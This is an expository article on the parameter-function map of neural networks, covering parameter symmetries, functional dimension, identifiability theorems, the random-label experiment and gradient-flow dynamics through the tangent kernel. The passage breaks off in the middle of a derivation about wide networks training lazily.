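# The parameter-function map in neural networks and what it would take to rethink it

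## What the parameter-function map is

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are its weights and biases. Training changes the parameters until the function does something useful, such as labeling photographs correctly. The parameter-function map gives the function that the network computes for each setting of the parameters. Training acts on the parameters, but whether the network answers correctly on new inputs depends only on the function they map to.

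To define it, write all the weights and biases of a network in one long list and treat the list as a single point $\theta$ in a space with one axis per number. The point is the parameter vector, and the space is the parameter space $\Theta$. The architecture is everything that stays fixed during training: the number of layers, the number of units in each, how the units connect, and which nonlinear function each unit applies. Once someone has chosen an architecture, every $\theta$ yields one function $f_\theta$ from inputs to outputs. The function space $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions that the architecture can express, and the parameter-function map is

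$$F: \Theta \to \mathcal{F}, \qquad \theta \mapsto f_\theta .$$

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) gave essentially this definition in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) call the same object the "realization function" in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, and Makridakis (2026) calls it the "realisation map" in *Variational Principles and Machine Learning*.

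For example, Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a small network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units, and a single output that they round to 0 or 1. With a bias on every unit, the network has $8 \times 40 + 41 \times 40 + 41 = 2{,}001$ parameters. A function from seven bits to one bit is a truth table with $2^7 = 128$ rows, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. They checked that the network can express almost all of these functions. The map takes a point with 2,001 continuous coordinates and returns one of these truth tables.

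Papers differ on when two parameter vectors compute the same function. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, require only that they give the same labels on a fixed, finite set of training and test inputs. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, compare exact real-valued outputs on every possible input. The first convention is coarser and groups many more parameter vectors together, so a statement about the map can be true under one convention and false under the other.

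### The loss passes through the map

Training needs a score. The loss $L(\theta)$ is a number that says how badly the network with parameters $\theta$ fits the training data, and a common choice is the average squared difference between its outputs and the correct ones. To compute that average one needs the function and the data. The weights matter only because they determine the function. So the loss is a composition:

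$$L(\theta) = \ell(F(\theta)), \qquad \ell(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $\ell$ measures distance to the data in function space, and the architecture enters only through $F$. Trager and colleagues describe $\ell$ as "almost always convex". Convexity means that the loss of a weighted average of two functions is never higher than the same weighted average of their losses, so every local minimum is a global one. The composite $L$ is usually not convex. Makridakis points out that the non-convexity of the problem in parameter space need not come from $\ell$ itself.

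Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, uses this factorisation to argue that the reasons why neural networks learn well should lie largely in $F$. People use the same $\ell$ for methods that perform far worse, such as polynomial approximation, but those methods have a different $F$. He adds that the argument is not airtight, since it assumes that other details of the optimiser have only second-order effects. The factorisation also fails when practitioners add weight decay, as they often do. This penalty on the size of the weights depends on $\theta$ directly, so two parameter vectors with the same function can have different losses.

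### Two models with the same functions

The smallest useful example has one input and no nonlinearity. Compare the models

$$f(x) = wx \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x) = abx .$$

The first model has one weight, $w$, and the second has two, $a$ and $b$, and can be pictured as a network with a single hidden unit. Both express exactly the same functions, the straight lines through the origin. In the first model, each line has exactly one parameter setting, so the line of slope 6 requires $w = 6$. In the second, any pair with $ab = 6$ gives that line, including $(2, 3)$, $(1, 6)$ and $(-2, -3)$. These pairs form a hyperbola with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Every other non-zero slope has its own hyperbola. For the zero function, $ab = 0$ whenever either weight is zero, so its parameter settings fill the two coordinate axes, which cross at the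 origin.

A fibre of the map is the set of all parameter vectors that compute a given function. Trager and colleagues proved how many connected pieces the fibres have for linear networks of any depth and width. For $abx$, their theorem gives two pieces at each non-zero slope and one at zero, as the picture suggests.

Since the two models have the same function space, they also have the same $\ell$ on any given dataset. If they behave differently when trained with the same method, the difference must come from how the parameters map to functions, not from which functions the models can express.

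### Gradient descent, priors and inductive bias

Gradient descent is the standard way to lower the loss. It starts from a random parameter vector, computes the gradient (the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest) and takes a small step the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is much cheaper and adds some noise. In either form the steps take place in $\Theta$. The function changes only as a consequence, by way of $F$, and a short step in parameter space can produce a large or a small change in the function.

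A Bayesian learner works differently. It begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each function before any data arrive. After seeing a training set $S$ it computes the posterior, the updated probabilities, by Bayes' rule:

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)} .$$

If the learner must fit the training data perfectly, Bayes' rule removes every function that gets a training example wrong and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Drawing $\theta$ at random and applying $F$ gives a prior over functions, called the function prior, even though nobody writes one into the network explicitly. SGD does not carry out Bayes' rule, so how closely its results resemble a Bayesian posterior has to be tested by experiment.

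Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some of the functions that fit its data over others. Every learner needs it. If the training set in the seven-bit example contains 64 of the truth table's 128 rows, then $2^{64}$ functions, about $2 \times 10^{19}$, fit it perfectly. Mingard and colleagues note that a learner that picks uniformly among these functions does no better than chance on the remaining 64 rows.

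*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) follows an older textbook distinction between a restriction bias, which excludes some functions, and a preference bias, which only ranks them. Polynomials illustrate the difference. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) observes that a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points should by default generalise terribly, whereas a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits generalises well. But *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) shows that a high-degree polynomial can also behave sensibly if the penalty on each coefficient grows with the order of its term. When the data lie on a straight line, such a model returns a straight line. Wilson's penalty changes the prior over the polynomial's coefficients but leaves its parameter-function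 map unchanged. This fits Skalse's statement that the inductive bias of a Bayesian learner with parameters depends on both its prior over the parameters and its parameter-function map.

Many accounts of networks describe the bias as favouring simple functions, and simplicity is usually formalised as low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object on some fixed universal computer. A string of 128 zeros has a short program ("print 0, 128 times"), but a typical record of 128 coin tosses has no program much shorter than one that contains the record itself. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, describe two well-known difficulties with this measure. Choosing a different universal computer changes the value by up to a constant, which is negligible for very complex objects but may not be for short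 strings like these truth tables. Also, no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so experimenters use substitutes, mostly measures of how well a compression algorithm shrinks the string.

### The random-label experiment

For decades, the standard explanation of why a learned model works on new data relied on the set of functions the model could express. Statistical learning theory measures the capacity of that set, which is roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is small relative to the amount of data, performance on the training set is a reliable guide to performance on new data. Large networks had far too much capacity by this standard, but they still worked on new data.

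Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this concern experimentally in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained several standard networks on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Then they replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same architectures again with the same optimiser and settings. The results below are for runs without weight decay or data augmentation.

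| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% | 10.61% |

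The Inception network memorised 50,000 random labels without a single error, but on new images it did no better than guessing, which scores 10% with ten classes. The same network trained on true labels classified most new images correctly. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning. When only some of the CIFAR10 labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels.

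The set of expressible functions, $\mathcal{F}$, is the same in both runs. Any guarantee that rests on that set alone must therefore cover the memorising run as well as the successful one, so it cannot explain the success. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reads the result as evidence that bounds based only on the architecture are usually too weak, not as evidence that networks cannot generalise. "Architecture" here means the set $\mathcal{F}$. An architecture also fixes how the parameters are distributed over the functions in $\mathcal{F}$, and the random-label experiment does not rule out an explanation based on that distribution.

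The table contains weak evidence in its favour. The Inception network and the three-layer fully connected network have nearly the same number of parameters, and both can memorise random labels perfectly, but their test accuracies on true labels differ by 33 percentage points. Turning on weight decay changed the Inception network's accuracy by less than one point. This evidence is weak because the two architectures also started from different learning rates.

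Wilson disputes that the experiment revealed anything peculiar to neural networks. He reproduced the CIFAR10 result with a Gaussian process, an older Bayesian method that places a prior directly on functions, and found that it also fits noisy labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably. Zhang and colleagues had already found that simple kernel methods, which are close relatives of Gaussian processes, could fit their training labels exactly and generalise well. Wilson's point seems right, but a Gaussian process has an explicit prior that one can inspect, while for a network one still has to explain what the corresponding preference among functions is and where it comes from. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that there was still no consensus on the answer. A more hopeful survey, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), argues that pieces of a theory are starting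 to emerge.

### Where the term comes from, and what people want to rethink

The phrase "parameter-function map" comes from Valle Pérez and colleagues, and the idea behind it comes partly from biology. Two of the three, Camargo and Louis, had just published the work with Dingle on input-output maps. One of its main cases was the map from RNA sequences (the genotype) to the shapes they fold into (the phenotype). Many sequences fold into the same shape, and some shapes have far more sequences than others. Dingle and colleagues report that, for sequences of 55 letters, fewer than 0.1% of the shapes account for half of all sequences. A network's parameters determine its function much as a sequence determines its shape, which raises the question of whether random parameters favour some functions as unevenly. The comparison now also appears in biology, where *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities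 via conditional complexity* (2025) lists deep neural networks beside RNA and proteins among the systems that show a bias towards simple outputs.

Proposals to rethink the map come in three kinds. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain generalisation mainly by the map, whereas many researchers had attributed it to SGD. Furman proposes a level of mechanism between weights and function, because a memorised table of sums and a general method for adding can agree on every input and still be different programs. Some researchers change the map deliberately. For example, Jacot and colleagues rescaled a network's weights, which kept the set of functions it could express but changed how strongly each weight affects the output.

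## When different parameters give the same function

In the model $abx$, the parameter vectors that give any particular non-zero slope form a hyperbola. Larger networks have the same kind of redundancy, and much of it comes from symmetries, which are transformations of the parameters that leave the function unchanged. For $abx$, multiplying $a$ by a non-zero number and dividing $b$ by the same number is a symmetry. With the number ½, it takes $(2, 3)$ to $(1, 6)$.

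### Symmetries of a small network

Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$f(x) = v_1\,\sigma(w_1x+b_1) + v_2\,\sigma(w_2x+b_2) + d .$$

The network has seven parameters. Each of its two hidden neurons has an incoming weight $w$, a bias $b$ and an outgoing weight $v$, and the output has a bias $d$. The nonlinear activation function is $\sigma$. Suppose the first neuron has $(w_1, b_1, v_1) = (2, -1, 3)$ and the second has $(w_2, b_2, v_2) = (1, 4, 5)$.

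Swapping the two neurons, each with its three numbers, gives a different parameter vector but the same function, because the sum has the same terms in another order. This permutation symmetry holds for any activation function, as long as every neuron in the layer uses the same one. A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ orderings.

A second symmetry depends on the activation function. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, and for any positive $c$ it satisfies $\sigma(cz) = c\,\sigma(z)$. One can therefore double the first neuron's incoming weight and bias and halve its outgoing weight:

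$$3\,\sigma(2x-1) = 1.5\,\sigma(4x-2).$$

Since $c$ can be any positive number, each hidden neuron contributes a continuous curve of equivalent parameter vectors. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) uses these redundancies to tighten bounds on network complexity and notes that the rescaling fails for activation functions such as tanh.

The tanh function has a discrete symmetry instead. It is odd, meaning that $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, so reversing the signs of all three of a neuron's numbers changes nothing: $3\tanh(2x-1) = -3\tanh(-2x+1)$. Each of $n$ neurons has two sign choices, and the layer has $n!$ orderings, so one function typically has

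$$n! \times 2^n$$

copies. For the two-neuron network this is $2 \times 4 = 8$. Three neurons give 48 copies, and ten give about 3.7 billion.

Attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each position in a text draws on the others, has a much larger family of symmetries. It multiplies the input vectors $X$ by a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$, and computes scores from the products of the results. For any invertible matrix $g$, replace $W_Q$ by $W_Q g^{-1}$ and $W_K$ by $W_K g^{\top}$. The scores stay the same:

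$$(XW_Qg^{-1})(XW_Kg^{\top})^{\top} = XW_Q\,g^{-1}g\,W_K^{\top}X^{\top} = XW_QW_K^{\top}X^{\top}.$$

The scores depend only on the product $W_QW_K^{\top}$, much as the slope of $abx$ depends only on $ab$. If the queries and keys have 64 entries each, $g$ has $64^2 = 4{,}096$ free entries for a single attention head. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this symmetry along with others for common components, such as batch normalisation and softmax.

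All of these hold for every possible input, but others hold only on the data at hand. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes one such case, in which the first layer's weights change only in directions in which the data have no component. For example, if one pixel is zero in every image of a dataset, the weights leading from it can take any values without changing the outputs on that dataset.

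### Functional dimension

The standard symmetries are permutation and rescaling for ReLU networks, and permutation and sign flips for tanh networks. Applying them to a parameter vector produces its standard copies, which all lie in the same fibre. The fibre may also contain other vectors. A parameter vector is identifiable if its fibre contains only its standard copies.

In *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) measure how much of the parameter space is redundant near a point $\theta$ by counting the independent ways the function can change when the parameters move slightly. For a finite set of inputs at which the output varies smoothly with the parameters, they form the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives with one row for each output on each input and one column for each parameter. The rank of this matrix is its number of linearly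 independent columns. The functional dimension at $\theta$ is the largest rank that any such set of inputs can give.

For $f(x) = abx$, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $bx$ and the derivative with respect to $b$ is $ax$. On inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_k$ the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} bx_1 & ax_1 \\ bx_2 & ax_2 \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ bx_k & ax_k \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row is a multiple of $(b, a)$, so adding inputs never raises the rank above 1. The model has two parameters but a functional dimension of 1, because moving along the hyperbola doesn't change the function. At the origin, both entries of $(b, a)$ are zero and the functional dimension drops to 0. Moving both weights from 0 to a small $\varepsilon$ gives a slope of $\varepsilon^2$, which is zero to first order. By contrast, the one-weight model $wx$ has functional dimension 1 everywhere.

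The points $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ both compute the zero function, but the functional dimension is 0 at $(0, 0)$ and 1 at $(1, 0)$. So parameter vectors in the same fibre can differ in how readily small steps change the function.

Grigsby and colleagues proved that the functional dimension of a ReLU network is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because rescaling uses up one direction per hidden neuron. For the seven-parameter network the limit is 5. Their version applies one more ReLU to the output, and it shows how far below the limit a network can fall. Compare two settings:

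$$\sigma\bigl(\sigma(x+1) + \sigma(x-1) + 1\bigr) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma\bigl(-\sigma(-x-1) + \sigma(x-1) - 1\bigr).$$

The left-hand function is flat at height 1 until $x = -1$, rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$, and then rises with slope 2. Small changes to the parameters can adjust its two bends, its two slopes and its starting height independently, so the functional dimension is 5. The right-hand function is $\max(0, x-2)$. Its first hidden neuron is active for $x < -1$, but the sum is negative there, so the output ReLU returns zero. Only the slope and the position of the bend can change, so the functional dimension is 2, and a five-dimensional set of nearby parameter vectors computes the same function.

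Functional dimension can vary within a fibre of this network too. Grigsby and colleagues compare two ways to compute $\max(0, x+1)$:

$$\sigma\bigl(\sigma(x) - \sigma(-x) + 1\bigr) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma\bigl(\sigma(x+1) - \sigma(-x-2)\bigr).$$

On the left, the two hidden neurons join at $x = 0$ to make one straight line, and a small change in either puts a bend there. The functional dimension is at least 4. On the right, the output ReLU cuts off everything the second neuron contributes, and the functional dimension is 2.

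Extra layers can also add redundant parameters. A chain of 100 ReLU layers with one neuron each has 200 parameters. The general limit on its functional dimension is 101, but the true maximum is 4. Each ReLU in the chain can only flatten part of what it receives, so the final function has at most one sloping piece between two flat ones. The positions of the two bends and the heights of the two flat pieces describe it completely. Grigsby and colleagues also proved that networks whose layers narrow from input to output reach the general limit.

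### Neurons that never fire

A ReLU neuron in the second hidden layer or later receives only nonnegative inputs. If all its incoming weights and its bias are negative, it outputs zero for every input and is called a dead neuron. Its incoming weights and bias can change freely as long as it stays dead, and its outgoing weights can take any values. With ten neurons in the layer before and ten in the layer after, that makes 21 free parameters, whereas an ordinary neuron has a single free direction, from rescaling. This is a hidden symmetry, which exists only in some parts of parameter space.

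A randomly initialised network has a positive probability of containing dead neurons. A neuron with $n$ inputs has $n$ weights and one bias. If each is independently as likely to be negative as positive, all of them are negative with probability $1/2^{n+1}$. Grigsby and colleagues calculate a lower bound of about 0.05 on the probability that a network with ten layers of ten neurons has at least one dead neuron. For twenty layers of twenty neurons, their lower bound is below 0.0002. The true probabilities may be higher, since a neuron can be dead even if some of its weights or its bias are positive.

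Some hidden symmetries involve only neurons that do fire. Consider

$$\sigma\bigl(\sigma(x+1) - 2\bigr) = \sigma\bigl(\sigma(x+1.5) - 2.5\bigr) = \max(0, x-1).$$

In the first expression, the inner neuron switches on at $x = -1$, but the outer neuron stays at zero until $x = 1$. The output therefore doesn't depend on where the inner neuron switches on, so one can shift that neuron's bias and correct for the shift in the next layer. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes this as the later layer hiding a boundary of the earlier one.

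### When the function determines the parameters

Hidden symmetries exist, but this doesn't tell us how common they are. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, proved the earliest of the main results for deep ReLU networks. They considered networks with a single output, at least two neurons in each hidden layer, and layers that never get wider from the input to the last hidden layer. For every such architecture and every bounded open set of inputs, they constructed a network whose function on that set determines its parameters up to permutation and rescaling, among "general" networks of the same architecture. The general networks exclude certain degenerate cases but include almost all networks. The result proves that a network with this property exists for each architecture, but not that most networks have it.

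Phuong and Lampert's proof uses the folds in the function, the places where its slope changes. A first-layer neuron produces a straight fold. A second-layer neuron produces a fold that bends where it crosses a first-layer fold, so the bends can be used to work out which layer a fold came from. Each fold then determines its neuron's weights up to scale. They built their network so that its folds cross often enough for this method to work layer by layer. When too few folds cross, the layers can't be distinguished using the folds alone.

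One such network is enough to show that no further transformation works across the whole parameter space, but individual parameter vectors can still have extra equivalents. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), Rolnick and Kording show that a positive-volume set of ReLU networks has symmetries beyond permutation and rescaling.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, removed the restriction on widths. They proved that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two has an open set of parameter vectors that are identifiable among all parameter vectors, not only among general ones. The maximum functional dimension of such an architecture is therefore exactly the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, and the theorem does not guarantee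 that the identifiable region in each one is large.

They also found that a network can have redundant parameters without having spare neurons. Some architectures have an open set of parameter vectors for which removing any single neuron changes the function, yet these vectors still have continuous families of extra equivalents.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues worked out how large the identifiable region is in one class of networks. These have two hidden layers, of widths $n_1$ and $n_2$, and the first is no wider than the input. The result covers generic parameter vectors, which leave out only a set of zero volume where special coincidences occur. When $n_1$ is at least two, a generic parameter vector fails to be identifiable exactly when at least one of these holds:

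- Some second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it never fires.
- Some second-layer neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it always fires. It then acts as a linear function, and part of its bias can move into the output bias.
- There is one first-layer neuron to which every second-layer neuron gives a positive weight, while all their other incoming weights and their biases are negative. The second layer then hides the point at which that neuron switches on.

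The test uses only the signs of the second layer's weights and biases, so one can find the identifiable share by counting. With $n_1 = n_2 = 2$ there are six signs and 64 patterns. Each second-layer neuron has 8 patterns, of which 2 have all signs equal, which leaves $6 \times 6 = 36$ combinations. Two of these hide a first-layer neuron, so 34 of the 64 patterns, or 53%, are identifiable. For larger networks Gegenfurtner and colleagues give the bounds

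$$1 - n_2\,2^{-n_1} - n_1\,2^{-n_1n_2} \;\le\; \text{identifiable share} \;\le\; \bigl(1 - 2^{-(n_1+1)}\bigr)^{n_2} .$$

With ten neurons in each hidden layer, the share is between 99.0% and 99.5%. Hidden symmetries are therefore common in very small networks of this class and rare in moderately wide ones.

For this class, an efficient algorithm can also decide whether two generic parameter vectors compute the same function. Deeper networks are harder because checking layers two at a time is not enough. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed a case with three ReLU layers in which each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable but all three together are not.

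### Reducible tanh networks

The fibres of a tanh network with one hidden layer are fully known. A parameter vector is reducible if a smaller network could compute the same function. By an older theorem of Héctor Sussmann, this happens in only four cases: a neuron has zero outgoing weight, a neuron has zero incoming weight, two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, or two neurons have incoming weights and biases that are negatives of each other. If none of these holds, the fibre consists only of the $n! \times 2^n$ isolated copies.

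Farrugia-Roberts (2023) described the reducible cases in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*. Suppose two neurons together compute $3\tanh(2x-1)$, with the first producing all of the output and the second having an outgoing weight of zero. The second neuron's incoming weight and bias have no effect, so they can be moved gradually to 2 and −1. Both neurons then compute $\tanh(2x-1)$, so the outgoing weight of 3 can be shifted gradually from the first to the second, keeping the total at 3. The neurons have then exchanged roles, and the function has stayed the same throughout.

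A spare neuron can serve as temporary storage in this way for any exchange or sign flip. Farrugia-Roberts used this to prove that every reducible fibre is connected, with a path of straight segments within the fibre joining any two of its points. If the function needs at most half the neurons, seven segments are always enough.

Reducible tanh parameters have zero volume, so a random draw has no chance of hitting one exactly. Farrugia-Roberts points out that training may still lead to them, because it does not draw parameters at random. Parameters with dead ReLU neurons fill regions of positive volume, so a random draw can land on them too.

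### Whether symmetries favour simple functions

Permutations and sign flips give every generic function the same number of copies. So even though each function has billions of copies, we can't infer that these symmetries make random networks favour simple functions.

Take a one-input tanh network with three hidden neurons. Among the 48 copies of an irreducible parameter vector, exactly one has positive incoming weights in decreasing order, ignoring ties. The parameter space therefore splits into 48 regions, each with one copy of every generic function. Now draw the parameters independently, using the same distribution for all three neurons and making it symmetric about zero. Each region has probability 1/48, and by symmetry a draw from any region gives the same distribution over functions. For any set $A$ of functions,

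$$P(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{48} \frac{1}{48}\,P(A \mid \text{region } i) = P(A \mid \text{region } 1).$$

Discarding 47 of the 48 regions would not change the function prior. If anything, the exceptions leave simple functions with fewer copies. When the two neurons of a two-neuron network are identical, swapping them leaves the parameters unchanged, so the discrete symmetries produce 4 distinct copies instead of 8.

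Fibres can also differ in size. In the seven-parameter network with a ReLU on its output, the output is zero for every input whenever $v_1$, $v_2$ and $d$ are all negative. If their signs are independent and equally likely, this happens with probability 1/8. The zero function therefore has probability at least 1/8 under the function prior, while any single non-constant function has probability zero.

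One can still compare non-constant functions by how often a random draw of parameters comes close to them. Near a parameter vector where the functional dimension is constant at $k$, the volume of parameters whose function lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of that vector's function shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^k$. The learning coefficient generalises this exponent. In the earlier pair of examples, halving $\varepsilon$ divides the volume by 4 around the parameters for $\max(0, x-2)$ and by 32 around the parameters for the function with two bends, so for small $\varepsilon$ a random draw comes close to the simpler function more often.

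That advantage does not establish a general rule. Grillo and Montúfar's examples have large fibres even though they have no spare neurons, so fibre size depends on more than the number of unused parts. Exact fibres also cannot explain much in wider networks if the result of Gegenfurtner and colleagues is typical, because nearly all parameter vectors there have only the standard equivalents. Rescaling still allows some differences, because the volume around a curve of rescaled copies depends on where the curve runs and how one samples the parameters.

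Parameters have much more room to vary without changing the function when one compares functions only on a finite set of inputs. A ReLU network with the same layer sizes as the seven-bit network of Valle Pérez and colleagues has 2,001 parameters and 80 hidden neurons, so its functional dimension over all real inputs can reach 1,921. On the 128 binary inputs, the Jacobian has 128 rows, so its rank is at most 128 and at least 1,873 independent directions leave all the outputs unchanged to first order. Rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 allows even more parameter changes. Unless an output lies exactly on the rounding threshold, a small enough step in any direction changes no label, so the fibre of a truth table generally fills a region with all 2,001 dimensions. These fibres differ in volume, and counting symmetries does not determine which truth tables have the largest.

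## How the map shapes gradient descent

When gradient descent takes a step in parameter space, the parameter-function map and the data determine how far and in which direction the function moves. The chain rule gives the exact relation.

### The tangent kernel

Collect the network's outputs on the $n$ training inputs in one vector $f$. The loss depends on $\theta$ only through these outputs, so

$$\nabla_\theta L = J^\top \nabla_f \ell .$$

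Here $J$ is the Jacobian, with one row per output and one column per parameter. The vector $\nabla_f \ell$ is the gradient in function space, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes with one output. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, the entries are the errors, $f(x_i) - y_i$.

When the learning rate is small, gradient descent closely follows gradient flow, a continuous motion of the parameters with velocity $-\nabla_\theta L$. The outputs then move according to

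$$\frac{df}{dt} = J\,\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -JJ^\top \nabla_f \ell = -K\,\nabla_f \ell .$$

The matrix $K = JJ^\top$ is the tangent kernel. Its entry for two inputs,

$$K(x, x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p},$$

is large when the same parameters push both outputs the same way. The formula also covers inputs outside the training set, where it determines how much an error on a training image changes the answer on a new one. If the entries connecting a new image to the training images were zero throughout training, the answer on the new image would never change. A network can therefore learn something about new inputs only through these entries.

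Some directions $v$ in parameter space leave the outputs unchanged to first order, so $Jv = 0$. The gradient has no component along them, because $v^\top \nabla_\theta L = (Jv)^\top \nabla_f \ell = 0$. In the ReLU network with 2,001 parameters and 128 binary inputs, the gradient is zero along at least 1,873 independent directions at any moment. These directions can rotate as the parameters move, so individual weights can still change. Without weight decay, however, gradient descent leaves a dead neuron unchanged if its incoming weights and bias are all negative, because no change in earlier layers can revive it.

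### Speed in the two-weight model

Take one training example with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, and use the loss $\tfrac12(f-1)^2$. For $f(x) = wx$, the kernel is 1 and the weight follows $dw/dt = 1 - w$. For $f(x) = abx$, the Jacobian is $(b, a)$, the kernel is $a^2 + b^2$, and the weights follow

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(1-ab).$$

Start at $a = b = 0.01$, where the output is 0.0001. The two weights stay equal, so the kernel is $2ab$, twice the output, and

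$$\frac{df}{dt} = 2f(1-f).$$

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows exponentially until it nears a limit. The table compares the two models when both start with an output of 0.0001. Time is the learning rate times the number of steps.

| Output reached | Time for $wx$ | Time for $abx$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 6.9 |

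The two-weight model starts slowly because its initial kernel is only 0.0002, which is 5,000 times smaller than that of $wx$. Once its output passes 0.5, its kernel exceeds 1 and it learns faster than $wx$, taking 2.3 units of time to get from 0.5 to 0.99, compared with 3.9 for $wx$. Starting both weights ten times smaller delays learning by another 2.3 units.

At $a = b = 0$ the kernel and the gradient are both zero. The origin is a saddle point, because the loss falls if both weights move away from it in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. Gradient flow from $(0.01, -0.01)$ converges to the origin, though a random start has no chance of landing exactly on the line $a = -b$.

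Zhao and colleagues point out that parameter vectors with equal loss can have different gradients. The pairs $(2, 3)$ and $(1, 6)$ both give slope 6, but their kernels are 13 and 37, so the slope changes almost three times as fast at $(1, 6)$.

### Conserved quantities

The fibre through $(a, b)$ runs in the direction $(a, -b)$, because small proportional changes of opposite sign leave the product unchanged. The gradient has no component in this direction, so

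$$a\,\frac{da}{dt} - b\,\frac{db}{dt} = 0 .$$

The left side is half the rate of change of $a^2 - b^2$, so $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant throughout training. This determines where on the final fibre the weights end up. Weights that start at $(0.01, 0.01)$ reach $(1, 1)$, and weights that start at $(2, 0)$ reach about $(2.06, 0.49)$. Both end points compute $f(x) = x$.

Larger networks have similar conservation laws. Zhao and colleagues compare them to Noether's theorem in physics, which derives conserved quantities such as energy from continuous symmetries. For each hidden neuron in a ReLU network, gradient flow conserves the sum of its squared incoming weights and bias minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. In a linear network, gradient flow conserves a matrix called the imbalance, $W_h W_h^\top - W_{h+1}^\top W_{h+1}$, for each pair of neighbouring layers $h$ and $h+1$. Two-layer linear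 networks without biases have no other independent conservation laws. It is an open question whether symmetries account for all the conservation laws in other architectures.

These laws are exact only for gradient flow. In the two-weight model, one step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by $1 - \eta^2(1-ab)^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and an output near zero, each step removes 1% of the imbalance. Large steps should therefore push the weights towards balance, and Zhao and colleagues describe experiments in which the imbalance fell exponentially at large learning rates.

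### Lazy training and feature learning

If the two-weight model starts at $(10, 0)$, its output is 0, almost the same as at $(0.01, 0.01)$. But $a^2 - b^2$ must stay at 100, so the weights stop near $(10.0005, 0.1)$ and the kernel only rises from 100 to 100.02. From $(0.01, 0.01)$, the kernel rises from 0.0002 to 2, a factor of 10,000.

The start at $(10, 0)$ is an example of lazy training, in which the kernel stays nearly fixed. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the starting parameters $\theta_0$:

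$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)^\top (\theta - \theta_0).$$

This approximation is linear in the parameters but can be highly nonlinear in $x$. Fitting it with squared error amounts to kernel regression, an older method that is much easier to analyse. In the other regime, called rich or feature-learning, the kernel changes substantially and the network's internal activations adapt to the data.

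Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that very wide networks train lazily under their scaling of the weights. The running example shows why. Add up $n$ copies of it,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i b_i x ,$$

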